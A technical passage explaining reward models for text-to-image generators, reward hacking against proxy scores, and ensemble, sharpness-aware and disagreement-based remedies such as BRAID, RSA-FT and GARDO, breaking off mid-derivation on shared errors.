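# Reward ensembles, multi-reward mixing and confidence-normalized rewards for image generators

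## Reward models for images and the gap between proxy and gold rewards

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a prompt into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and remove it over tens of steps until an image remains. They learn this from huge collections of captioned images, including many that nobody would ask for, so developers usually add a second training stage that pushes the generator towards images people like. Having people judge every image in that stage would be too slow and expensive, so developers use a reward model, a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a number meant to predict human judgement. Because this number is only a prediction, it can keep rising with enough training while the images get worse.

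### What reward models take in and put out

Many reward models build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared vector space, where an image and its caption lie close together. *CLIPScore* (2021) turned CLIP into a metric by taking the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector, multiplied by 2.5 in the form that *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) restates. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, without human preference data, so the score measures how well an image matches the text but gives little information about whether people would like the image.

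The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image by running a small network on its CLIP image features. It doesn't use the prompt, so a lovely sunset scores high even when the user asked for a train. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictor was trained on human ratings of photographs and generated images.

ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series take in a prompt and an image and put out a single score. They learned from comparisons, in which a person looked at images made from the same prompt and said which was better. The training objective is nearly the same for all of them. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two images, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

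$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

and training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. A lead of one point means a predicted preference of 73%, a lead of three points 95%.

The models differ in their base network and in who judged the images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from BLIP, another image–text network, and used 136,892 comparisons from annotators who ranked images for 8,878 prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) produced PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on 583,747 examples from a web app, where users judged images for prompts they had written. HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, is also a fine-tuned CLIP, and its 798,090 choices came from 57 contractors. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and assembled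 1.17 million comparisons, some of them involving real photographs. Its network predicts a mean and a spread for each score, and the loss averages the formula above over the spreads of both images' scores, so doubtful labels have less influence on training.

Comparisons within one prompt don't fix a reward model's zero point, and different reward models give raw scores on different scales. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) scored images from the open generator FLUX.1-dev and got averages of 22.7 from PickScore, 1.1 from ImageReward and 0.29 from HPSv2.1. Anyone combining reward models must first account for these differences.

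Vision-language judges take a written instruction along with the prompt and the image, and answer in text, with a score or a verdict on which of two images is better. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such judge, UnifiedReward, trained on about 236,000 examples covering images, videos and answers to questions about them. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a successor that writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

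Rule-based rewards need no preference data. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two, each of which depends only on the features it checks. The first runs an object detector over the image and checks the number, colour and position of the objects. For counting, the reward is $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three apples gets 0.6 if the prompt asked for five. The second reads the text in the image and counts the edits $N_e$ needed to turn it into the requested string of $N_{\text{ref}}$ characters. The reward is $\max(1-N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, so a sign with OPFN instead of OPEN gets 0.75.

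### Five ways to optimize against a reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues produced candidates by varying the starting noise and the wording around the prompt. Human raters preferred the image PickScore scored highest to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Each image kept requires the computation of generating n images.

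Reward-weighted fine-tuning moves the cost into training. The developer scores a set of images and continues ordinary training on them, with each image's loss multiplied by its reward. A blunter variant, RAFT, trains only on the top-scoring images and then repeats the cycle. Xu and colleagues tried both with ImageReward as the scorer and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator. In human comparisons with the original generator, the weighted version won 39.5% of the time. RAFT won 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three, a slide that Xu and colleagues put down to overfitting. (They were promoting a rival method, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

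Policy-gradient training treats each denoising step as a random action and makes the actions that led to high-scoring images more probable. The common version now is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Liu and colleagues carried over from language models to flow-matching generators. For one prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each image's advantage, which sets the direction and size of its training update, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

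$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four images have rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this formula as the generic method. Adding ten points to every reward would not change the advantages, because only the relative spacing within the group matters. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences when all the scores in a group are close, which causes a separate problem.

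Most reward models are neural networks, so one can also differentiate through them. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels shows how to change the image to raise the score, and backpropagating it through the denoising steps shows how to change the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, does this from a randomly chosen step near the end of denoising, because ImageReward's scores don't separate good images from bad ones much earlier. The fine-tuned generator won 58.8% of comparisons with the original. Backpropagation is efficient because each image provides a full gradient, whereas a policy gradient method gets only a single number per image. However, it needs a differentiable reward, which excludes rewards such as object counts. Shen and colleagues also argue that training only on the late steps makes overfitting to the reward more likely.

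Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Wang and colleagues generate several images for a prompt, use UnifiedReward to sort them pairwise into winners and losers, and keep the highest-scoring winner $x^w$ and the lowest-scoring loser $x^l$. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the noise added to $x$, minus the same error for a frozen copy of the original model. With a constant $\lambda$ for the strength of the training, the loss for a pair is

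$$-\log \sigma\big(-\lambda\,[\Delta(x^w)-\Delta(x^l)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss falls as the model improves on the preferred image relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Every mistake the reward model made in labelling the pairs is still in the data, even though the formula doesn't include the reward model.

Training of this sort often includes a KL penalty to limit how far the fine-tuned generator moves from a frozen reference copy. The penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far the distribution of generated images has moved.

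### Proxy, gold and the gap between them

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy stands for, roughly how people would judge the images if they could rate every one. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy's improvement since training began minus the gold reward's improvement. Suppose both are measured as win rates against the original generator, and both start at 50%. If the reward model now predicts a win rate of 80% but people prefer the new images only 60% of the time, the proxy has gained 30 points and the gold reward 10, so the gap is 20 points.

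Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the gold reward flat or lower it. A gap between the two can therefore open well before the images get worse overall. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, under which a proxy is hackable if some generator that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference generator.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, measured the typical curve. Their generator was a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that needs only a few steps. They used eight, few enough to backpropagate through the entire generation. They trained it for 10,000 iterations at each of several KL weights $\beta$ and compared the reward model's predicted preference with actual human preference. The two nearly coincided at large $\beta$. As $\beta$ fell, both rose, but predicted preference rose faster. Human preference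 peaked at $\beta=10^{-4}$ and then dropped, while predicted preference kept climbing and the images turned noisy. The peak isn't visible in the proxy's curve, so Shekhar and Zhang needed human judgments to locate it.

Rule-based rewards produce the same pattern. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on the text-reading reward alone, without a KL penalty. After 600 steps, that reward rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the images became less varied. A run with a KL weight of 0.01, and without the division by the standard deviation, kept HPSv3 at 9.89 but raised the text reward only to 0.86. Liu and colleagues found that a penalized run can reach the same reward as an unpenalized one if it trains for longer. The penalty therefore works but slows training, and He and colleagues object that it restrains the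 generator equally where the reward model is right and where it is wrong.

### What stands in for gold

Human raters are the closest thing to a gold reward, and they often disagree. Shen and colleagues quote agreement between annotators of 65.7% on the ImageReward test set and 59.7% on HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, where chance would give 50%. The original papers give somewhat different numbers. The 65.7% looks like a slip, because Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement between annotators, and Wu and colleagues report 65.7% as the accuracy of HPSv2 on that test set. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement between two single annotators, whereas Ma and colleagues, almost certainly using a different measure, put the dataset's average "convergence" at 59.9%, against 76.5% for their own HPDv3.

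How often annotators agree depends on which images they compare. In Wu and colleagues' data, they agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0. Fine-tuning experiments usually compare a generator with a slightly altered copy of itself, so agreement there is probably nearer the low end. Random disagreement does average out over many images. HPSv3 matches the human choice on 76.9% of HPDv3's test pairs, but when Ma and colleagues used it to rank whole generators, its ranking had a 0.94 correlation with the human ranking.

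Because human studies are slow, most papers rely on held-out metrics, which are reward models used only for evaluation, never for training, checkpoint selection or filtering. These metrics reveal a lot of reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that training a generator on an object-detector reward lowered its human-preference scores, and that training on HPS lowered its detector scores. Vision-language judges are also used as held-out metrics, but they miss some defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had visible defects and the other had none, and UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 of them.

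The more serious problem is an error that the held-out metric shares with the proxy, because evaluating more images does not remove it. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, another GRPO method. Scores rose on three held-out metrics (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor), but the share of images that human raters called excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%, and the share they called excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. Shekhar and Zhang's results with HPSv2 as the reward show a similar pattern. PickScore and ImageReward were clearly lower for the run without a penalty than for the run with a KL penalty, but the aesthetic predictor gave the unpenalized run the highest score of the nine methods compared.

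The main doubt about remedies that change the reward itself is that several reward models could be wrong together in training, just as three can be in an evaluation. A reward ensemble scores each image with several reward models and uses their average, their minimum, or an average minus a penalty for disagreement. Multi-reward training optimizes many rewards at once, either through a weighted sum or by selecting images that no other image from the same prompt beats on every reward (Pareto selection). Confidence normalization also scores the image against contrasting prompts, which are worded like the original but differ in meaning, and gives less weight to a high score if the image scores high on those prompts too.

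## Averages, minima and disagreement penalties

All the optimization methods described so far work from one number per image, so an ensemble needs a rule for turning several scores into one. Suppose $k$ reward models give an image $x$ the scores $r_1(x),\dots,r_k(x)$. The simplest rule is the mean,

$$\bar r(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x)$$

A more cautious rule takes the minimum, $\min_i r_i(x)$, so an image is only as good as its worst score. The variance penalty sits between them. It starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple of the disagreement among the members:

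$$r_\lambda(x)=\bar r(x)-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2$$

The developer chooses the constant $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the rule is the plain mean, and larger values punish disagreement more heavily.

These rules have long been used in optimization and reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models, and most later work on generators builds on its versions. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum, taking the worst case over an ensemble of rewards derived from separately trained models. TextNorm, an image method based on contrasting prompts, uses the variance penalty.

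These methods assume that reward models make different mistakes. Training pushes a generator towards images with inflated scores, but an image that inflates one model's score may not inflate the others. In that case, the mean dilutes the inflated score, the minimum excludes it, and the variance penalty lowers the reward because the scores disagree.

### Putting the scores on one scale

These rules don't work well on raw scores, because reward models use different scales. PickScore averaged 22.7 and ImageReward 1.1 on Shen and colleagues' images, so the minimum of the two would almost always be the ImageReward score, and PickScore would have little effect. The variance would mostly reflect PickScore's larger numbers.

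The mean is less sensitive to offsets, because adding a constant to one member's scores doesn't change which image has the highest mean, but differences in spread still affect the ranking. When He and colleagues trained on text reading without a KL penalty, the average HPSv3 score fell by 1.59 points and the average ImageReward score by 0.22. In a raw mean of the two, the first drop would count about seven times as much as the second, only because the scores use different units.

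The usual repair is to standardize each member on a fixed set of reference images, for example outputs of the original generator:

$$z_i(x)=\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of member $i$'s scores on the reference images. One point now means one standard deviation for every member. Another method, which He and colleagues use, replaces each image's score with its rank. Neither method makes the scores equally important to people. For example, a customer who ordered a shop sign may care only about spelling accuracy, even if prettiness is scored on the same scale.

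Copies of a single reward model trained from different random seeds should also be checked for constant offsets. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so two copies can agree on every ranking and still differ by a constant. This constant shifts every image's mean score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but it affects which copy supplies the minimum.

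The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score becomes ten times larger, the means grow tenfold and the variances a hundredfold, so $\lambda$ must be one tenth as large to produce the same choices. A value that worked for one set of reward models can't be reused for another without checking the scale of their scores.

### Four images, three rewards

Suppose three reward models, already on a common scale, score four images made from the same prompt.

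| Image | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.2 | 0.0956 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.0089 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.8 | 0 |

Among A, B and C, a developer who used only the first reward would pick A, which might be a garish, oversaturated picture that happens to score well on that reward. Choosing by the mean would give C, and choosing by the minimum would give B.

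With the variance penalty, C's combined score is $0.633-0.0089\lambda$, while B's stays at 0.6 because its scores are all equal. C therefore ranks first until $\lambda$ reaches $0.0333/0.00889=3.75$, where the two tie, and B ranks first beyond that. A never ranks first because it has the lowest mean and by far the largest variance.

Suppose we add D, a polished portrait with six fingers on one hand, which people would rate at 0.3 and all three models rate at 0.8. D has the highest mean and the highest minimum. Its variance is zero, so the penalty doesn't lower its score, and raising $\lambda$ only increases its lead over A and C. Every ensemble rule therefore picks D. Disagreement between the models exposed A, but they all overrate D by the same amount. The next section covers how often this happens with real reward models.

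### What each rule costs

Averaging reduces the effect of an inflated score but doesn't remove it. Coste and colleagues point out that training can exploit a single ensemble member that overestimates, even if all the others are accurate. If A's first score rose to 1.5, its mean would be 0.67 and it would overtake C, although two of the three models would still rate A worst.

Taking the minimum prevents that, but it lets the lowest-scoring model determine the reward. Suppose the second reward model in the table scored every image 0.3 lower. The four minima would be −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, all from the second model. The developer would be running three reward models but training on only one, which is as open to hacking as any other single reward.

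Noise has a similar effect. If each score is the true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum of three scores is on average $0.85\sigma$ below the true quality, and the minimum of five is $1.16\sigma$ below it. Reward models are probably noisier on unusual images, so taking the minimum lowers their scores more, whether the images are good or bad. If $\sigma$ were the same for every image, all scores would fall by the same amount and the bias wouldn't matter. Adding members also lowers the minimum further, and a very noisy member will supply the minimum more often than the others.

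In a two-member ensemble, the standard deviation of the scores is half the gap between them, so the minimum equals the mean minus one standard deviation. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes disagreement with a fixed weight of one. Coste and colleagues see an advantage in having no weight to tune, but they also warn that the rule can be conservative enough to hurt performance.

Taking the minimum also causes a problem when the developer backpropagates through the reward, because the gradient comes only from whichever member currently scores lowest. For image A, only the second model contributes until its score passes the third model's, and then only the third contributes. Training can then alternate between members, with each step raising one member's score without accounting for the others. The mean avoids this by averaging all the gradients.

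The gradient of the variance penalty is less obvious. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\nabla r_\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[1-2\lambda\,(r_i-\bar r)\big]\nabla r_i$$

so each member has a weight that shrinks as its score rises above the mean. With $\lambda=3.75$, the three weights for image A are −0.75, 1 and 0.75. The first weight is negative, which means that training actively lowers the first reward. That is welcome if the first reward is wrong about A. If it is right, and the other two models have missed something good, the penalty removes a real improvement.

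The same property can produce strange rankings. Compare B, which scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), with an image that scores (1.0, 0.6, 0.6). Every member scores the second image at least as high as B, yet the variance penalty ranks it below B for any $\lambda$ above 3.75. The mean never does this, and the minimum at worst gives the two images equal scores.

A variance penalty also ignores whether the outlying score is high or low. Scores of (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 1.0) have the same mean, 0.6, and the same variance, 0.08, so they receive the same penalty. In the first case, though, the low score may reflect a defect that the other models missed, while in the second the high score may be a mistake.

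Every training image must also pass through every member of the ensemble, which takes more compute and memory than running one network. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its main objection to ensembles for language models and looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs fewer resources and works with one reward model.

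### Early evidence: language models and BRAID

Coste and colleagues needed a gold reward they could query thousands of times, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the labels were used to train much smaller proxy reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters. They ran the main comparisons both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members, which shared the same data and settings and differed only in their random seeds.

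In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules scored higher on the gold reward than a single reward model did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning, where taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty at $\lambda=0.1$. So training on the mean moved the model towards answers on which the members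 disagreed.

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of the minimum to image generators. Its method, BRAID, assumes that the developer has a fixed set of scored examples and can't collect more. BRAID trains several reward models on resampled versions of that set (bootstrapping), then fine-tunes the generator on the minimum of their scores, together with a KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps the generator from producing things that aren't proper images, and the minimum keeps it away from proper images on which the reward models had little data.

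The theory behind BRAID states exactly what an ensemble has to get right. Let $\hat r(x)$ be the learned reward, $r(x)$ the true one, and $g(x)$ the amount the method subtracts for uncertainty. The assumption is that

$$|\hat r(x)-r(x)|\le g(x)$$

for every image the original generator can produce. If it holds, the penalized reward $\hat r-g$ never exceeds the true reward, so training can't profit from an overrated image. Uehara and colleagues then prove a bound on the fine-tuned generator $\hat p$. For any rival generator $\pi$,

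$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r]\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})+2\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[g^2]}$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator, $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $C_\pi$ measures how much more often the rival produces some image than the scored data contains it. In words, the fine-tuned generator can't be much worse than any rival that stays near the original model and near the data.

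The assumption fails for Image D. The members agree on it perfectly, so an uncertainty estimate based on their disagreement is zero, even though the actual error is 0.5. The theorem is sound, but it does not cover ensembles whose members can share errors.

In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple prompts such as "cat" and "dog". As the proxy reward, they trained a smaller network with four bootstrapped heads to predict the LAION aesthetic predictor's scores for 255,490 photographs from an aesthetics dataset. The gold reward was the LAION predictor's score, set to zero whenever LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified the requested object as missing from the image.

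The comparison run used a single learned reward with the same KL weight as BRAID. Its average gold reward went from 5.79 before training to 6.23, 6.87 and 6.48 at the first three checkpoints, then fell to 0.20 at the fourth, where 389 of 400 images no longer contained the requested object. Without LLaVA and the zero rule, this collapse would have been easy to miss, because the LAION predictor gave high scores to nearly identical images whatever the prompt.

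BRAID's images scored higher than this baseline's in the published plot, which has no accompanying table of averages. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Uehara and colleagues used the gold reward to choose settings and stopping points, so it wasn't strictly a held-out metric. And the proxy learned from labels that the gold model had produced, so its errors came mainly from gaps in the data and the network's small size. Reward models trained on human choices can also inherit biases from the people and pictures in their training data, and resampling the same data four times won't reveal those biases.

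### A minimum around a single image

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, CVPR 2026) presents a way to take an ensemble minimum with only one trained reward model. The method is motivated by a known weakness of image classifiers, whose output can change completely after a change in the pixels too small to see. Reward models are similar networks, and a generator trained by backpropagation through one receives exactly the gradients that would find such changes.

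Their remedy, RSA-FT, replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward of any image within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

Each shift $\delta$ can be thought of as a slightly displaced copy of the reward model, so this is the minimum rule over an infinite ensemble. The copies cost no training. Checking them all is impossible, so Kim and Sim take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest, $\delta=-\rho\,\nabla r/\|\nabla r\|$. For small $\rho$ the result is approximately

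$$\tilde r(x)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$$

which has the same shape as the variance penalty: a score minus a charge for unreliability. Steepness takes the place of disagreement, on the theory that a score which drops sharply after a tiny change in the image was never trustworthy.

RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. In each update, the generator makes an image and the reward model scores it. The method computes the small change to the pixels and the small change to the weights that would each lower the score fastest. It then generates the image again with the altered weights, adds the pixel change, scores the result, and uses the gradient of this worst-case score to update the original weights.

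To test the theory, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and recorded how steep the reward was around the generated images during training. As steepness rose, scores from two models not used in training tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Both correlations come from a single training run, in which many things change together, so they can't show that steepness caused the decline.

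The improvement was clearest with AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward through a random number of denoising steps. On prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, ordinary AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a small case of reward hacking. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore reached 21.53. ImageReward rose from −0.07 to 0.03 with ordinary AlignProp and to 0.53 with RSA-FT.

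That comparison is unduly favorable to RSA-FT, since ordinary AlignProp had barely learned anything. On the same generator and prompts, adding RSA-FT to ReFL raised HPSv2.1 from 34.95 to 35.81 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13. For DRTune, a related method, RSA-FT raised ImageReward from 0.842 to 0.903 according to both the text and the supplement. The main table lists 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT, which is almost certainly a misprint.

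The supplement to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the two perturbations separately. With AlignProp, changing only the image gave an HPSv2.1 score of 30.98, changing only the weights gave 31.56, and changing both gave the 32.02 above. With DRTune, either change alone slightly lowered PickScore, so the claim that each helps in every case is too strong. Gains on the larger FLUX.1-dev were small, with ReFL's HPSv2.1 score rising from 30.16 to 30.32 and its PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64. RSA-FT had mixed effects on drift from the original generator's output, measured by FID, a distance between two collections of images. It reduced ReFL's drift from 76.4 to 48.7 but slightly increased DRTune's from 88.8 to 92.9.

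Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 with and without RSA-FT. Depending on the generator and the training method, participants preferred the RSA-FT version 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% for match to the prompt. Kim and Sim call the study too small to be conclusive. It is still more informative than another set of metric scores, and participants favored RSA-FT in all eight comparisons.

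RSA-FT can catch a score that depends on fragile pixel patterns, but it does little to correct a broad bias. If a reward model overrates saturated colours, it will also overrate them in every image within a distance of $\rho$, so the minimum over those images will be nearly as inflated as the original score.

### GARDO: disagreement as a switch

The methods so far train directly on the combined score. GARDO (He et al., December 2025) instead trains on a single proxy reward. It uses disagreement only to decide which images get a KL penalty, so that the penalty doesn't slow learning where the proxy is right.

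GARDO measures disagreement with win rates. In a batch of $B$ images, the win rate of image $i$ under some reward is the share of the batch that it beats:

$$w(y^i)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[\,y^i>y^j\,]$$

The uncertainty of the image is its win rate under the proxy $\tilde R$ minus its average win rate under $K$ auxiliary reward models $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_K$:

$$U(x^i)=w\big(\tilde R(x^i)\big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\big(\hat R_n(x^i)\big)$$

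He and colleagues use two auxiliaries, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, both small enough to add almost nothing to the running time. The formula uses only ranks, so the scores don't need a common scale. Unlike the variance, the measure is also one-sided, since an image gets a high value only when the proxy ranks it much higher than the auxiliaries do.

If the first reward in the table is the proxy and the other two are the auxiliaries, image A beats all three rivals on the proxy and none on the auxiliaries, so its uncertainty is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. B gets −0.375, C gets −0.125 and D gets −0.25. A switch that penalizes the most uncertain image would correctly pick A. It would not penalize the six-fingered portrait, for the same reason as before.

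At the start of training, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, or two or three in a group of 24 images from one prompt. These images keep their reward and advantage, and the penalty pulls the generator back towards the reference copy on them. The penalty's weight is 0.04, compared with 0.01 in the run that penalizes every image, so averaged over all images it is about 40% as heavy.

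The 10% share is meant to grow by a tenth when the average uncertainty in a batch is higher than any in the last 20 epochs, and to shrink by a tenth when it is lower. Under the published formula, however, wins and losses balance out over a batch, so the average uncertainty is always zero if no scores are tied, as with the four images above. Only ties in the proxy reward change it. In practice the share stayed at around 10%.

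Two other parts of GARDO make its results harder to interpret. It resets the reference copy to the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, and at least every 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the generator changes more than how far. It also multiplies every positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that look different from the rest.

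The main test is the text-reading task on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These are the scores He and colleagues report, all after 600 steps except the untuned model's. The uniform-penalty run also dropped the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Text reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic (used by the switch) | ImageReward (used by the switch) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
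| None (original generator) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |

Training with GARDO learns the text task almost as fast as training with no penalty, and the HPSv3 score ends where it started instead of falling 1.59 points, as it does without a penalty. The uniform penalty does slightly better than GARDO on HPSv3 and PickScore but is six points behind on the text reward after the same number of steps. GARDO's advantage here is speed, so a developer with time to spare could stay with the uniform penalty and, judging by these metrics, lose nothing in image quality.

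It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the disagreement measure. Without the diversity term, the HPSv3 score drops to 9.22, about half a point below the original generator. The switch and the moving reference copy together recover about 70% of the loss, and the diversity term recovers the rest. The published tables include no run with the switch alone, and none that applies the penalty to a random 10% of images, which would test whether disagreement is a good way to choose which images to penalize.

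Aesthetic and ImageReward determine which images the penalty applies to, so they influence training and are not held-out metrics as defined here. He and colleagues list them among their "unseen" metrics because neither is part of the reward. The only independent metrics are HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore, with CLIPScore rising from 28.2 to 28.7. These are also reward models, so none of the scores in the table comes from a person.

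The protection weakened with longer training and was incomplete on a second task. After 1,400 steps, the text reward reached 0.96 and HPSv3 slipped to 9.51. When the proxy was the object-detector reward for composition, training for 2,000 steps without a penalty raised the detector score from 0.63 to 0.95 but cut HPSv3 from 9.70 to 6.73. GARDO also reached 0.95, with HPSv3 at 9.27, still below its starting value. The uniform penalty ended with HPSv3 at 10.17 but a detector score of only 0.81.

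GARDO did better still with DiffusionNFT, a training method quite different from GRPO. After 400 steps on the same composition task, it had a detector score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for the uniform penalty. However, the images became much more alike. Diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57 despite the diversity term, though this was still the best figure among the DiffusionNFT runs.

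A developer who already has three reward models could train on all of them instead of using a switch. He and colleagues tried this with a reward made of 0.8 times the text score, 0.1 times the aesthetic score and 0.1 times ImageReward, without a KL penalty. The text reward, which measures the main task, rose much more slowly than under GARDO. Their plot covers only this reward, so it doesn't show whether the mixture produced better or worse images.

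## How errors shared by reward models limit an ensemble

Every rule in the previous section failed on the six-fingered portrait because all three reward models overrated it by the same amount. Real reward models have errors that are partly shared and partly independent, and an ensemble helps less when more of the error is shared.

Take $J$ reward models on a common scale, and split the score that model $j$ gives image $x$ into three parts:

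$$r_j(x)=q(x)+c(x)+u_j(x)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is the error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is model $j$'s own error. For the portrait, $q=0.3$, $c=0.5$ and every $u_j$ is zero. The mean of the scores is $q+c+\bar u$, and the minimum is $q+c+\min_j u_j$. The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the $u_j$, because $q$ and $c$ are the same for every model. So all three rules leave $c$ in the final score unchanged.

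### The variance that averaging leaves

Assume that errors average zero over the images for a prompt, that the shared and individual parts are uncorrelated, and that every model's total error has variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by $J$ but does nothing to $c$, so the error of the mean score, $\bar e=c+\bar u$, has variance

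$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With fully independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the ensemble is worth:

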